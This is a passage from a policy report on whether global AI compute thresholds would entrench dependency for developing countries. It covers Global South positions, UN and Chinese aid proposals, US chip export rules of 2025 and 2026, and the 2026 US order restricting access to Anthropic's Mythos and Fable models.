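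Many states did not sign the Call, including the United States, China, and every South Asian and Latin American state. France and Britain did not sign either, but both argued for stronger oversight at the Council two days later, so a missing signature does not prove opposition. The Call remains open for other leaders to endorse.

### Does the Global South oppose limits?

The September record doesn't support this common summary of the debate. The table sorts the fourteen lagging states discussed above by what their leaders said or signed that month.

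| State | What its government said or signed | Bearing on limits |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | No regulation in advance | Against, on principle |
| India | Every nation may develop its own models | Against a cap or a foreign licence |
| Nigeria | No surrender to "paranoia" | Wary, but names no rule |
| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, skills, affordable access | None stated |
| Barbados, DR Congo | States must help to shape the rules they live under | Open to rules, content unspecified |
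| Pakistan | Takes pacing seriously, fears gatekeeping | In favour, on a condition |
| Türkiye | Wants a UN convention; signed the Call | In favour of binding rules of some kind |
| South Africa | Wants an African role; signed the Call | In favour of exploring a threshold body |
| Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, UAE | Signed the Call | In favour of exploring a threshold body |

Three of the fourteen governments resist limits, and eight support some form of restraint or a body that could monitor a threshold. Kazakhstan and Türkiye are not members of the G77, and it is debatable whether Singapore and the United Arab Emirates belong to the Global South. Without those four, three governments still resist limits and four lean in favour. It would be more accurate to say that many of these governments object to limits written by others, and that only a few object to limits as such.

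The sample is not representative. Jahangir and Hendrix picked their eleven governments from 128 that mentioned AI, probably because they had said something quotable, and the signatories of the Call selected themselves. Most states far from the AI frontier are in neither group. Someone could classify all 128 speeches in a few days, and I would trust that count far more than this one.

Speeches are good evidence of a government's priorities because a foreign minister gets only a few minutes. When one government after another spends that time on access and participation, those issues matter more to them than where a threshold falls. Speeches can also reveal red lines, as India's does. But they are poor evidence of how a government would vote on a specific proposal, such as a licence requirement for training runs above 10^26 FLOP with free cloud access for signatories. The vote would depend on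 the offer, pressure from Washington and Beijing, and advice from ministries that had no part in the speech. Many small states have probably never worked out a position.

### China's place in the joint text

The G77's statements are also hard to interpret because China has a say in the wording, and some of it closely fits Chinese interests. When the group asks for technology transfer mainly from developed countries, it puts little pressure on China, which counts itself as a developing country. The April request to discuss unilateral coercive measures would put American chip controls on the agenda. But the request may not have come from China, because it would also suit Cuba and Iran, two members that have been under American sanctions for decades.

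The joint text also avoids naming the companies that dominate AI. In July the group said only that capabilities and computing infrastructure "remain highly concentrated". That month, two civil-society coalitions from the same countries, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, wrote more bluntly that "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations" dominate AI and control more than 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*. A Congolese or Bangladeshi diplomat might well agree, but could not easily get that sentence into a text that China has to accept.

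China may also explain the G77's silence on thresholds, since a threshold at 10^26 FLOP would immediately bind Chinese companies, but Argentina and Kenya could hardly have agreed on a sentence about thresholds even without China. Statements by groups that don't include China would help to separate these two explanations. If the African Group or the least developed countries call for a threshold while the G77 stays silent, China's influence becomes the more likely cause. If they are also silent, thresholds probably aren't a priority for them yet.

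China's position would matter most if a draft with a numerical compute limit reached the General Assembly. The group usually asks for special treatment for developing countries. If a compute threshold exempted every country that calls itself developing, it would exempt China's frontier companies, which would defeat the purpose of the limit and ensure that the United States rejected it. Lagging states that wanted an exemption for themselves would have to define it by something China doesn't share, such as low income or a small stock of chips, and that would go against the interest of China, the partner that speaks alongside them.

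## Demands for finance and shared computing power, and what has been delivered

The usual answer to the charge that compute thresholds lock in dependency is to offer developing countries the money, technology and computing power they ask for at the UN. A lagging state would give up or postpone its chance to train frontier models, and richer states would help it with AI in return. By December 2026, lagging states had received many promises of help, but few included a budget and hardly any specified a number of chips.

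### Using, adapting and training a model

Offers of "access to AI" vary widely, and some may only let a ministry use a model through an online account. The model stays on its owner's machines, and the owner can raise the price or close the account.

A user can fine-tune a model by downloading its parameters and training it a little further on chosen examples, such as court rulings in Amharic. The developer cannot take the adapted model back. Fine-tuning takes modest hardware. Sixteen H100-class chips running for a week at 35% of full speed perform about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is plenty for a model of moderate size.

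Training a new model near the frontier takes about 370,000 such chips running for 90 days, if today's largest runs use about 10^27 FLOP. Only a state that can do this, alone or with partners, could completely replace its foreign suppliers.

A compute threshold restricts training but, unless it is very low, barely affects the use or adaptation of models. Help with using or adapting models therefore does not make up for the training a country would give up under a cap. It may still be a good exchange for a country that was never going to train a frontier model.

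### A floor under the AI divide

The most detailed plan comes from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments asked for options for funding AI capacity-building through voluntary contributions. Guterres responded in July 2025 with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) (A/79/966). The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks the Compact's commitments, lists the report as a completed milestone, but the fund the report proposes does not exist yet.

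Guterres sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have weak connections, unstable electricity, few experts and usually no national AI strategy. Tier 1 countries run early pilots on basic computers in universities or government offices, and tier 2 countries have national data centres or mid-sized clusters. Tier 3 countries use AI widely across the economy. Only tier 4 countries develop their own large models.

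The proposed Global Fund for AI would give tier 0 countries a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", meaning enough skills, computing power, data and ready-made models to experiment safely, along with a national strategy and some international cooperation. The definition doesn't specify a number of chips. Guterres thinks the most viable start for countries in the two lowest tiers may be a little local computing supplemented by cloud services, because it costs less at the outset. Countries that start this way would rely partly on machines owned by others.

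Such a fund would initially need $1 billion to $3 billion, and would move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years. Some might reach tier 2. No country in the plan would reach tier 4, so the fund would help states use and adapt AI but would not help them train models anywhere near a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

Staff who understand computing would also be useful in negotiations, because a government needs at least one person who can tell whether a proposed limit would affect its universities. At the Bridgetown summit in November, Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never before taken part in a discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

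### Where the money would come from

Governments and philanthropists would provide most of the fund's money. A steering committee of donors, recipients, UN bodies and other interested parties would guide spending, and independent experts would assess proposals. Recipients could get some grants only after meeting agreed targets, a method the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria already uses. The Global Fund has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002.

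Guterres also suggests several less familiar sources:

- Large technology platforms could donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions.
- Donor governments could make binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and the fund could sell bonds against those pledges to get the money sooner. Vaccine bonds of this kind nearly doubled the funding of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, in their first five years.
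- Creditors could cancel part of a country's debt if the country spent an equivalent amount on AI.
- Development banks could add loans to the fund's grants.

To raise the lower target of $1 billion from a 0.05% donation, the platforms would have to count $2 trillion of transactions. At 0.01%, they would need $10 trillion. The model for this idea is an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for Unitaid, a global health agency, since 2006. That is roughly $130 million a year, and at that rate raising $1 billion would take nearly eight years. Debt relief would provide little cash to a government that had already stopped paying the cancelled loan, and the government would still have to find the money for AI.

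In July 2026 Guterres promised to present recommendations for the fund soon, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026), but the fund was still a proposal in late November. He leaves office at the end of December, so the next Secretary-General will have to persuade the donors.

Regional money would not reach everyone either. In early 2025 an African AI summit resolved to create a $60 billion fund for the continent. Even if the fund covered all 54 African countries, the recent announcements might still miss 48 vulnerable states elsewhere, according to a United Nations report. The report also warns that several announcements gave no clear source of funds. A large announced sum is therefore poor evidence that a laboratory in Zambia will get any chips.

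### What the fund could buy

One H100 chip cost about $31,000 in 2025. Rental prices vary, and the figures below assume $2 per chip-hour. At 35% of full speed, a chip performs about 1.26 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. A run of 10^27 FLOP then needs about 794 million chip-hours, which would cost:

10^27 / (1.26 × 10^18) × $2 ≈ $1.6 billion

This covers computing only. Staff, data and failed experiments would add a good deal.

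| How the whole fund is spent | With $1 billion | With $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for one cluster, running for 90 days | 32,000 chips; 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 97,000 chips; 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Rented chips for one training run | 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Equal shares for 92 vulnerable states, a third of each share on chips | 117 chips per state; 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days | 350 chips per state; 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days |

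The first row leaves out buildings, networking and electricity, so a real cluster would be considerably smaller. Renting looks better because the fund would pay for only a few months, but it would be left with only one model, which the leaders would overtake within a year or so. At the upper target, the fund could match one frontier training run, perhaps two, before closing.

The last row is closer to what Guterres has in mind, although the fund would probably begin with fewer than 92 countries and give each of them more. The one-third share for chips is a guess, since the money also has to pay for training people, collecting data and writing strategies. A state with 350 chips could adapt good open models and train small ones from scratch, but its largest 90-day training run would use only about a thousandth of 10^27 FLOP. Newer chips do more per dollar, so the same money would buy somewhat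 more computing power today, but no plausible change in price would close that gap.

India's government has budgeted about $1.25 billion for its national AI programme, with a little under half of that for shared computing. The total exceeds the lower funding target for all the poorest states combined. India has the tax revenue to do this, which most tier 0 countries lack.

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would cover even the small donated clusters, so a donor that supported the agreement would be paying for machines whose larger jobs would need American and Chinese approval. Neither the fund's plan nor the draft addresses this.

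### Regional pools and the Bridgetown summit

Several states with small budgets can get more out of them by sharing one cluster. If ten states each had money for 117 chips, each could run its own 117 all year, or they could pool them and each use all 1,170 for 36 days. The total computing is the same, but a job that would take a state ten weeks alone would take one week in the pool. The states would also need only one building and one team of engineers, and one member could use the machines while another was preparing its data.

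The drawback is that the host country controls the building and the electricity, and somebody, perhaps the largest contributor, has to decide who uses the computers first.

Richer states could do much more by pooling resources. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) estimates that European and other "bridge powers", meaning countries between the two leaders and the rest, could probably train frontier models within a few years by combining their computing power. Keeping up afterwards would probably take far more investment. The proposal relies on existing and planned clusters, and on researchers abroad who might return. Ten tier 0 countries have few clusters or researchers to combine, so pooling gives them a useful shared laboratory but not a place at the frontier.

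Barbados and the UN held the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. One of the participants' main proposals was for governments, companies and philanthropists to give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action urges the same groups, along with financial institutions, to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua does not report a sum, site or number of GPUs.

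Before the summit, UN officials expected calls and pledges but no negotiated outcome. The summit covered two subjects that diplomats often discuss separately. Participants called for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, while Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

Guterres asked governments for a multilateral framework, within a year, to manage AI risks. allAfrica reports that it would include shared safety measures, common testing methods, transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support to help every country apply these measures. It contains no training threshold. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, had earlier described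 the framework as neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries would use it to build their own safety institutions.

Those institutions are scarce where they are most needed. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. An incident team costs far less than a computing cluster and would be useful whether or not countries agree on a threshold.

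### Technology transfer, open models and the New Delhi summit

Technology transfer means that the owner of a technology passes on what another country needs to use it or make it. For AI, this could include model parameters, training code, chip designs or engineers' experience. The G77 regularly asks for technology transfer. The South Centre, a Geneva research body that belongs to developing countries, goes further than most and wants governments to mandate it, as set out in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

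A mandate to transfer AI technology would be hard to carry out because private companies own most of it. Their governments would have to compel or pay them, and neither Washington nor Beijing shows much sign of doing so. Transferring frontier training methods would also worry people who support a threshold for safety reasons, because it would spread the ability that the threshold restricts.

Open models avoid the ownership problem because one country's use of a published model takes nothing away from another's, which is why some people want to treat open models as public goods. Somebody still has to pay for the training, and each user needs hardware to run the model. The South Centre favours open-source AI because it lets countries adapt tools to local languages without tying themselves to one supplier. Guterres argues that adapting shared models takes less time and money than building new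 ones, and proposes a global collection of working examples.

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 took a similar direction. It was the first of the global AI summits held in a developing country, and access was one of its main themes. Its declaration took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary, non-binding framework for wider access to basic AI resources. It also backed a Global AI Impact Commons, where countries can find and copy applications that have worked elsewhere. These commitments concern using and adapting AI, and oblige no government to provide money or chips.

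Voluntary wording is common in this field. The *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, made at the COP31 climate conference in Türkiye in November, calls access to finance, data and computing capacity essential but affirms that its objectives "create no new obligations". The South Centre's complaint that countries need "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes" applies to both texts.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

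China has gone furthest in setting up a permanent body. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more joined soon afterwards, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China. SESEC lists 16 members in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean and three in Europe. The list includes Brazil, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, but not India, Nigeria or Bangladesh.

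Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa joined WAICO and signed Finland and Norway's call for control of frontier AI. These governments evidently see no need to choose between Chinese help and a European-led safety initiative.

WAICO offers training and joint research, a platform that matches countries' needs with suppliers, and support for the UN's work on AI. It also promises to encourage open-source AI. The founding agreement covers only civilian AI. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) describes Beijing's wider package for the Global South as training, infrastructure and more influence over global rules. At the same conference, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning". That view would be hard to reconcile with a low compute threshold.

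Members take on fairly ordinary duties under the agreement, which Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, reviews article by article. They pay annual contributions, which the organisation's Council sets using the payment classes of the Universal Postal Union and may adjust for a country's ability to pay. A member that leaves must give at least a year's notice and still owes anything it has not paid. The Council tries for consensus and otherwise decides by two-thirds of those present and voting, as long as two-thirds of the members attend. These rules give China no veto, and if 26 of the 38 members attended, 18 votes could carry a decision.

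But the agreement also lets WAICO align its members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Magliveras thinks the organisation could adopt binding principles without a new treaty and then bring them to the UN. A small member that relied on Chinese training and equipment would probably hesitate to support a compute threshold that China opposed, whatever the voting rules.

WAICO has yet to deliver much. Three countries must ratify its agreement before it takes effect, and in November China became the first of 38 founding members to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Magliveras warns that WAICO could therefore start with three members and hold a valid meeting with two. One vote would then be enough for a decision if the other member abstained. WAICO's published aims do not specify a budget or a number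 of chips.

### American exports and development loans

The main American offer is a sales programme. In an executive order of July 2025, President Trump told the Commerce Department to support exports of American AI packages made up of chips, cloud services, models and applications, and made federal financing available for the packages the department selected. Buyers could get better hardware, and get it sooner, than any UN fund could supply, but they would be customers, and the financing would help American companies win their business. A buyer with enough money could in principle get the means to train models as well as use them, subject to export licences.

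The World Bank and other development banks can lend on easier terms than private investors, and the UN notes that such banks already pay for some AI projects. Guterres suggests that they could help to finance the proposed fund, on the model of the vaccine bonds, for which the World Bank acts as treasurer. Loans are better suited to a data centre that earns money than to a tier 0 country, which has to repay the loan even if nobody pays to use the machines.

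The table sets the main aid offers side by side.

| Offer | Promised | Paid or in use by early December 2026 | What it would provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | A target of $1–3 billion | Nothing, because the fund does not exist | Using and adapting |
| African AI fund | $60 billion | No confirmed payments | Depends on its projects |
| Regional GPU pools | No sum or number of GPUs | None reported | Adapting, and some small-scale training |
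| New Delhi charter and commons | Voluntary cooperation | No funding attached | Using and adapting |
| WAICO | Training, matching with suppliers, open-source work | Not fully operating | Using and adapting |
| UN capacity-building network | A network of national centres | Over 20 countries had nominated centres by July | Mostly skills |

None of these offers requires a country to accept a compute threshold. That protects recipients from pressure, but a state could accept a limit and then lose its aid when a donor's budget changed. The ozone treaty's fund is part of the same agreement as the limits it helps countries meet. An AI treaty could make a similar link by starting a lagging state's limits only after the promised equipment had arrived.

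### Can aid make dependence worse?

Critics of AI aid argue that it can tie a country more tightly to the donor. A foreign government provides chips, cloud accounts and models. Local engineers learn to use them, and ministries store their records in formats designed for them. When the grant ends, the country has to pay the donor's companies or rebuild its systems.

Some of the offers could plausibly lead to dependency. Under Guterres's proposal for in-kind aid, companies would offer cheap or at-cost services in return for access to new markets and skilled workers. Free computing credits are a good way to find future customers. WAICO's matching platform could likewise steer members to Chinese suppliers. SESEC likens WAICO to China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, and leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards in practice. An AI package with a service contract could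 work much like the foreign-owned machinery that Dos Santos described in Latin America.

Defenders of aid reply that a country with no chips and few engineers already depends on foreign suppliers, usually without any say over the terms. Aid can leave it with things the donor cannot easily remove, such as trained people, data in local languages, downloaded models and machines it owns. A country that can run an open model itself can also refuse a bad price. The reply is persuasive for that sort of aid but much weaker for credits on one company's cloud, because the credits expire and the recipient then has to pay for services it has become used to.

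Having several donors helps too, as long as the systems they supply work together. Kenya could train engineers through WAICO, use a UN-supported centre and rent American chips. But a ministry with three engineers may find it harder to maintain systems from three suppliers than to accept one supplier's terms.

Asked at Bridgetown whether Barbados should have a "kill switch" for a foreign company's models, Mottley agreed and said that the buyer's ability to stop had to be "a condition of the sale". This would protect a country from a model that misbehaves but not from a supplier that withdraws, and a government could hardly use the switch if its hospitals had no alternative to the model.

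A recipient can ask for terms that cover both dangers. The contract could give it the right to move its data and adapted models elsewhere at the donor's expense. The contract could also fund a yearly test of running hospitals on local machines, and require the next payment to go towards fixing any failures before buying anything new.

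## What happened when access to chips and models was restricted by country

While governments and the UN discuss widening access to AI, the United States has restricted it by country three times since January 2025, through a worldwide rule on chips, an order covering two Anthropic models, and, last month, another chip rule. These cases are good evidence on two of the five claims about compute thresholds: that control of chips gives a few states power over the rest, and that everyone else ends up renting from a few approved suppliers.

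### How the AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries

The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The rule would require exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, and whether they got one would depend largely on the buyer's country.

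| | First tier | Middle tier | Bottom tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 18 allies and partners, such as Germany, Japan and Taiwan | About 150 countries, such as India, Brazil and Poland | States under US arms embargoes, such as China, Russia and Venezuela |
| Advanced chips | No quota | Licences up to a national quota | Refusal by default |
| Copies of the most advanced closed models | Allowed, under security rules | Refusal by default | Refusal by default |

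The first tier contained twelve western European states, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. CSIS points out that the middle tier grouped India, Israel and Switzerland with Yemen. The middle tier also included NATO members such as Poland and the Baltic states. CSIS suspects that Washington wanted partners whose export controls matched its own. Myanmar and Syria were in the bottom tier with China because of arms embargoes unrelated to AI.

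### Quotas for the middle tier

The rule measured chip imports by total processing performance, a speed rating that gives one H100 about 15,800 points. A middle-tier country could import chips totalling 790 million points, or about 50,000 H100s, from 2025 to 2027. Once it reached that limit, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export office, would refuse further licences.

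An organisation could buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence and without using up any of the national quota. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government could double its quota by aligning its export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. A company could also apply for trusted status, which came with a separate allowance.

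The last column below shows the largest training run each allowance could support in 90 days if all the chips were in one cluster and ran at 35% of full speed.

| Route | H100 equivalents | Largest 90-day run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per organisation per year | 1,700 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| National quota, 2025–27 | 50,000 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| National quota doubled by government agreement | 100,000 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
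| Trusted company from the middle tier, by 2027 | 320,000 | 8.7 × 10^26 |

These limits would hardly have affected a university or health ministry, and India's entire public pool of chips would have fitted within the national quota. But the cluster Reliance planned at Jamnagar was more than three times the limit even for a trusted company.

The quota would shrink relative to the frontier, because the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year. After two years, it would be a sixteenth as large compared with the leaders' runs. CSIS warns that the quota would shrink as chips improved, because 50,000 H100s have the same total rating as only about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s, but those fewer chips would provide the same computing power.

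### A compute threshold that moved

The rule also contained a compute threshold. Exporting the parameters, or weights, of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations would require a licence, and BIS would by default refuse one for any recipient headquartered outside the first tier. A Brazilian bank could still use such a model over the internet but could not hold a copy. According to CSIS, the stated aim was to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier.

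The control applied abroad to models trained on chips covered by American export rules. A company in São Paulo that trained a closed model above the threshold on such chips would have needed the US government's permission to send the parameters to a customer, even one in Brazil. It would have needed no permission to publish them for everyone. CSIS expected this difference to push middle-tier countries towards open models, a field in which China publishes the most.

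The threshold could also rise without a new rule. BIS exempted any model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best model already published, so a newcomer that had only caught up with open models would have stayed exempt. This exemption partly answers the claim that a fixed threshold eventually catches latecomers. A treaty could copy it, though it suits a limit meant to prevent misuse better than one meant to prevent loss of control.

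### Conditions for trusted data centres

Companies based in the first tier could apply for "universal" status. One approval let them build data centres in most of the world, as long as they put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the first tier and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

Companies from the middle tier could apply only for "national" status, country by country. BIS expected applicants to list their current and potential customers, remove Chinese AI chips and networking equipment from their supply chains, and prove that their chips had not left the country. Every trusted data centre needed guards or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time, and its operator had to report its chips to BIS twice a year. If either government cancelled the agreement between them, BIS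 could withdraw the company's status.

Under either status, an operator needed further permission to train a model above the threshold outside the first tier, or for a customer based outside it. An operator with 320,000 H100s in Jakarta would have owned enough hardware for a training run of nearly 10^27 FLOP but would have needed an American licence for a run much above 10^26 FLOP. It could still have fine-tuned an advanced model, using up to 25% of the compute used to train the original, and run finished models for customers.

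CSIS thought that these conditions would favour American cloud companies. A Malaysian data centre owner has to repay the loan on its building while it waits for approval, so it might lease the space to a universal operator that could install chips at once. The operator's customers would then build their software and train their staff around its services, which would make switching later expensive.

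### The security argument

The White House defended the rule by arguing that advanced AI could help hostile states build weapons of mass destruction, attack computer systems and surveil their populations, and that smugglers were sending chips to China through other countries. It also said the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough to need no licence. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* adds that quotas fixed for three years would give industry some predictability. Some lagging states would have gained from the rule. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had needed a licence for every advanced chip, and the rule would have let them place small orders without one.

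The concern about smuggling has proved fairly well founded. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Indonesian officials who inspected its subsidiary there found server racks with no chips in them.

Besides security, the White House considered it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, opposes relying mainly on restriction and wants the United States to offer its partners plenty of computing power below the frontier. But Egan would keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, and would supply useful applications to other countries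 partly "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". This is close to the dependency that critics describe, except that Egan thinks partners would benefit from it.

The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) described the rule as creating a "two-tiered world order" in which a small group of countries would dominate the rest. CSIS worried more that middle-tier states would resent the rule. In its view, most of them were never going to lead in AI, but they would react differently to being forbidden to compete than to being unable to win.

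### Withdrawal and the Gulf deals

The quotas never took effect. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, BIS told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. No country reached its limit, so nobody can measure how much compute lagging states would have lost under the quotas. Governments' responses are easier to observe.

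Some countries protested the restrictions, while others negotiated for access. That same month, the Trump administration announced partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. As Egan describes the agreements, the Emirati one would let the country import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year and build a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Over three years, those imports would total at least thirty times the standard quota. The Saudi agreements included more than $80 billion of AI investment by Saudi and American companies. In July, Egan wrote that the security terms were still under negotiation and recommended safeguards to ensure that neither state overtook the United States in computing power.

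The Gulf states had energy and state capital to offer. A poor country without either gained little when the quotas were withdrawn, because its quota had allowed far more chips than it could afford. The aftermath also helps to separate the effect of the restriction from the effect of poverty. The American share of newly acquired AI compute still rose in the first half of 2026, after the quotas had gone. American companies were spending enormous sums at the time, so this doesn't prove that quotas are harmless, but lifting them evidently did not spread chips around the world.

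The states in the middle tier had the most to lose. CSIS expected the rule to hit Malaysia hardest, followed by India, with Brazil the most affected country in Latin America. Malaysia's data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, but much of this growth came from foreign companies, including Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The chip quota would mostly have cost Malaysia investment and rent, since few of the chips in these data centres were going to train Malaysian models. Australia, in the first tier, stood to gain much of the business.

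### The rule of November 2026

BIS took eighteen months to publish a successor. The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally removed most of the old one, including the control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule has no national quotas and no compute threshold for models. Its stated target is China. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) says China had been training models on chips in other countries' data centres.

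Two parts of the rule affect lagging states. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company or its subsidiary. Anyone supplying a data centre anywhere in the world also needs a licence if they know it will provide more than 12 million points of computing (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed state. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or stop. Even a small operator in Nairobi would have to check who its customers' parent companies are.

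The exemption for American buyers is the clearest support so far for the claim about approved suppliers. A Brazilian cloud company needs a licence to fill a data centre in São Paulo with chips, while an American competitor in the same city only has to make sure its supplier reports the sale. This fits poorly with Washington's stated policy. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that the administration wants to help partners build "meaningful AI sovereignty" without locking them in to one vendor, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports, Standards, Financing to New Global Strategies*. The administration also plans to send up to 5,000 American volunteers and advisers abroad over five years.

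Southeast Asian governments responded mostly by promising to cooperate. Singapore said it did not condone companies that used its name to evade other countries' laws, and it asked Washington for details. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was prepared and would examine data centres more closely. Malaysia was already checking whether anyone had re-exported chips, and Indonesia asked its industry about the likely effects. Experts told CNA that the rule could damage the region's reputation and dampen its AI plans (*US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, 2026).

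There is little data on the rule's effects because it is about two weeks old. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled in that time. If the figure is roughly right, the loss falls on countries with large data-centre plans. Countries with no data centres lose nothing for now, but they will have to follow the rule if they build any.

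### Restricted models: Mythos and Fable

The restrictions on models began with a company's decision. In April 2026, under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. If Anthropic chose partners mainly on that basis, it would rarely have picked an institution in a small state. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so the number affected by an attack on its electricity company could not come close to that figure, however many chips the country owned.

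The programme reached Europe on 2 June. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey) reports that organisations such as NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that ENISA was invited but later learned that access was no longer possible, so the agency may never have used the model. Some organisations that had joined earlier kept their access. Neither account mentions a recipient in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, but both are about Europe, so this is weak evidence that there were none.

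ENISA lost its place because of an American order. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use the newer Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a related model for general use. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as a letter to a single company and calls it unprecedented. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, and left its older models running.

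Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the flaws uncovered this way were minor and that other public models could find them too. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent process set out in law.

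The department later allowed release to named partners. On 30 June it dropped the order, after what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called an evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such reversals undermine global AI safety and governance.

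How much compute a country had made hardly any difference to whether it lost access. Germany lost the two models at the same moment as Ghana, because Anthropic controlled the machines the models ran on. Compute matters more afterwards, because a country with chips and engineers can move its services to an open-weight model. The eighteen-day loss probably did little harm to most users, who could go back to an older model. An order covering all of Anthropic's models could do more harm. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, has a partnership to give Claude to 50,000 employees across 56 countries, and such an order could cut them all off in an evening.

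Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that the episode exposed Sweden's dependence on a private company and a foreign government. They propose that the bridge powers train models jointly, although they estimate that Europe has only about a tenth of America's working AI compute. Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping came three months later and concerned pacing, but the June order was already an example of gatekeeping.

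### How a national order differs from a treaty threshold

These cases show that governments with authority over chips and models will use it, sometimes against allies, and that their exemptions can favour their own companies. They are weak evidence that a threshold stops latecomers from catching up, because the quotas never constrained anyone and the June order restricted the use of models, not training. They also differ from a treaty threshold in who consents to the limit, what it is for and who can lift it.

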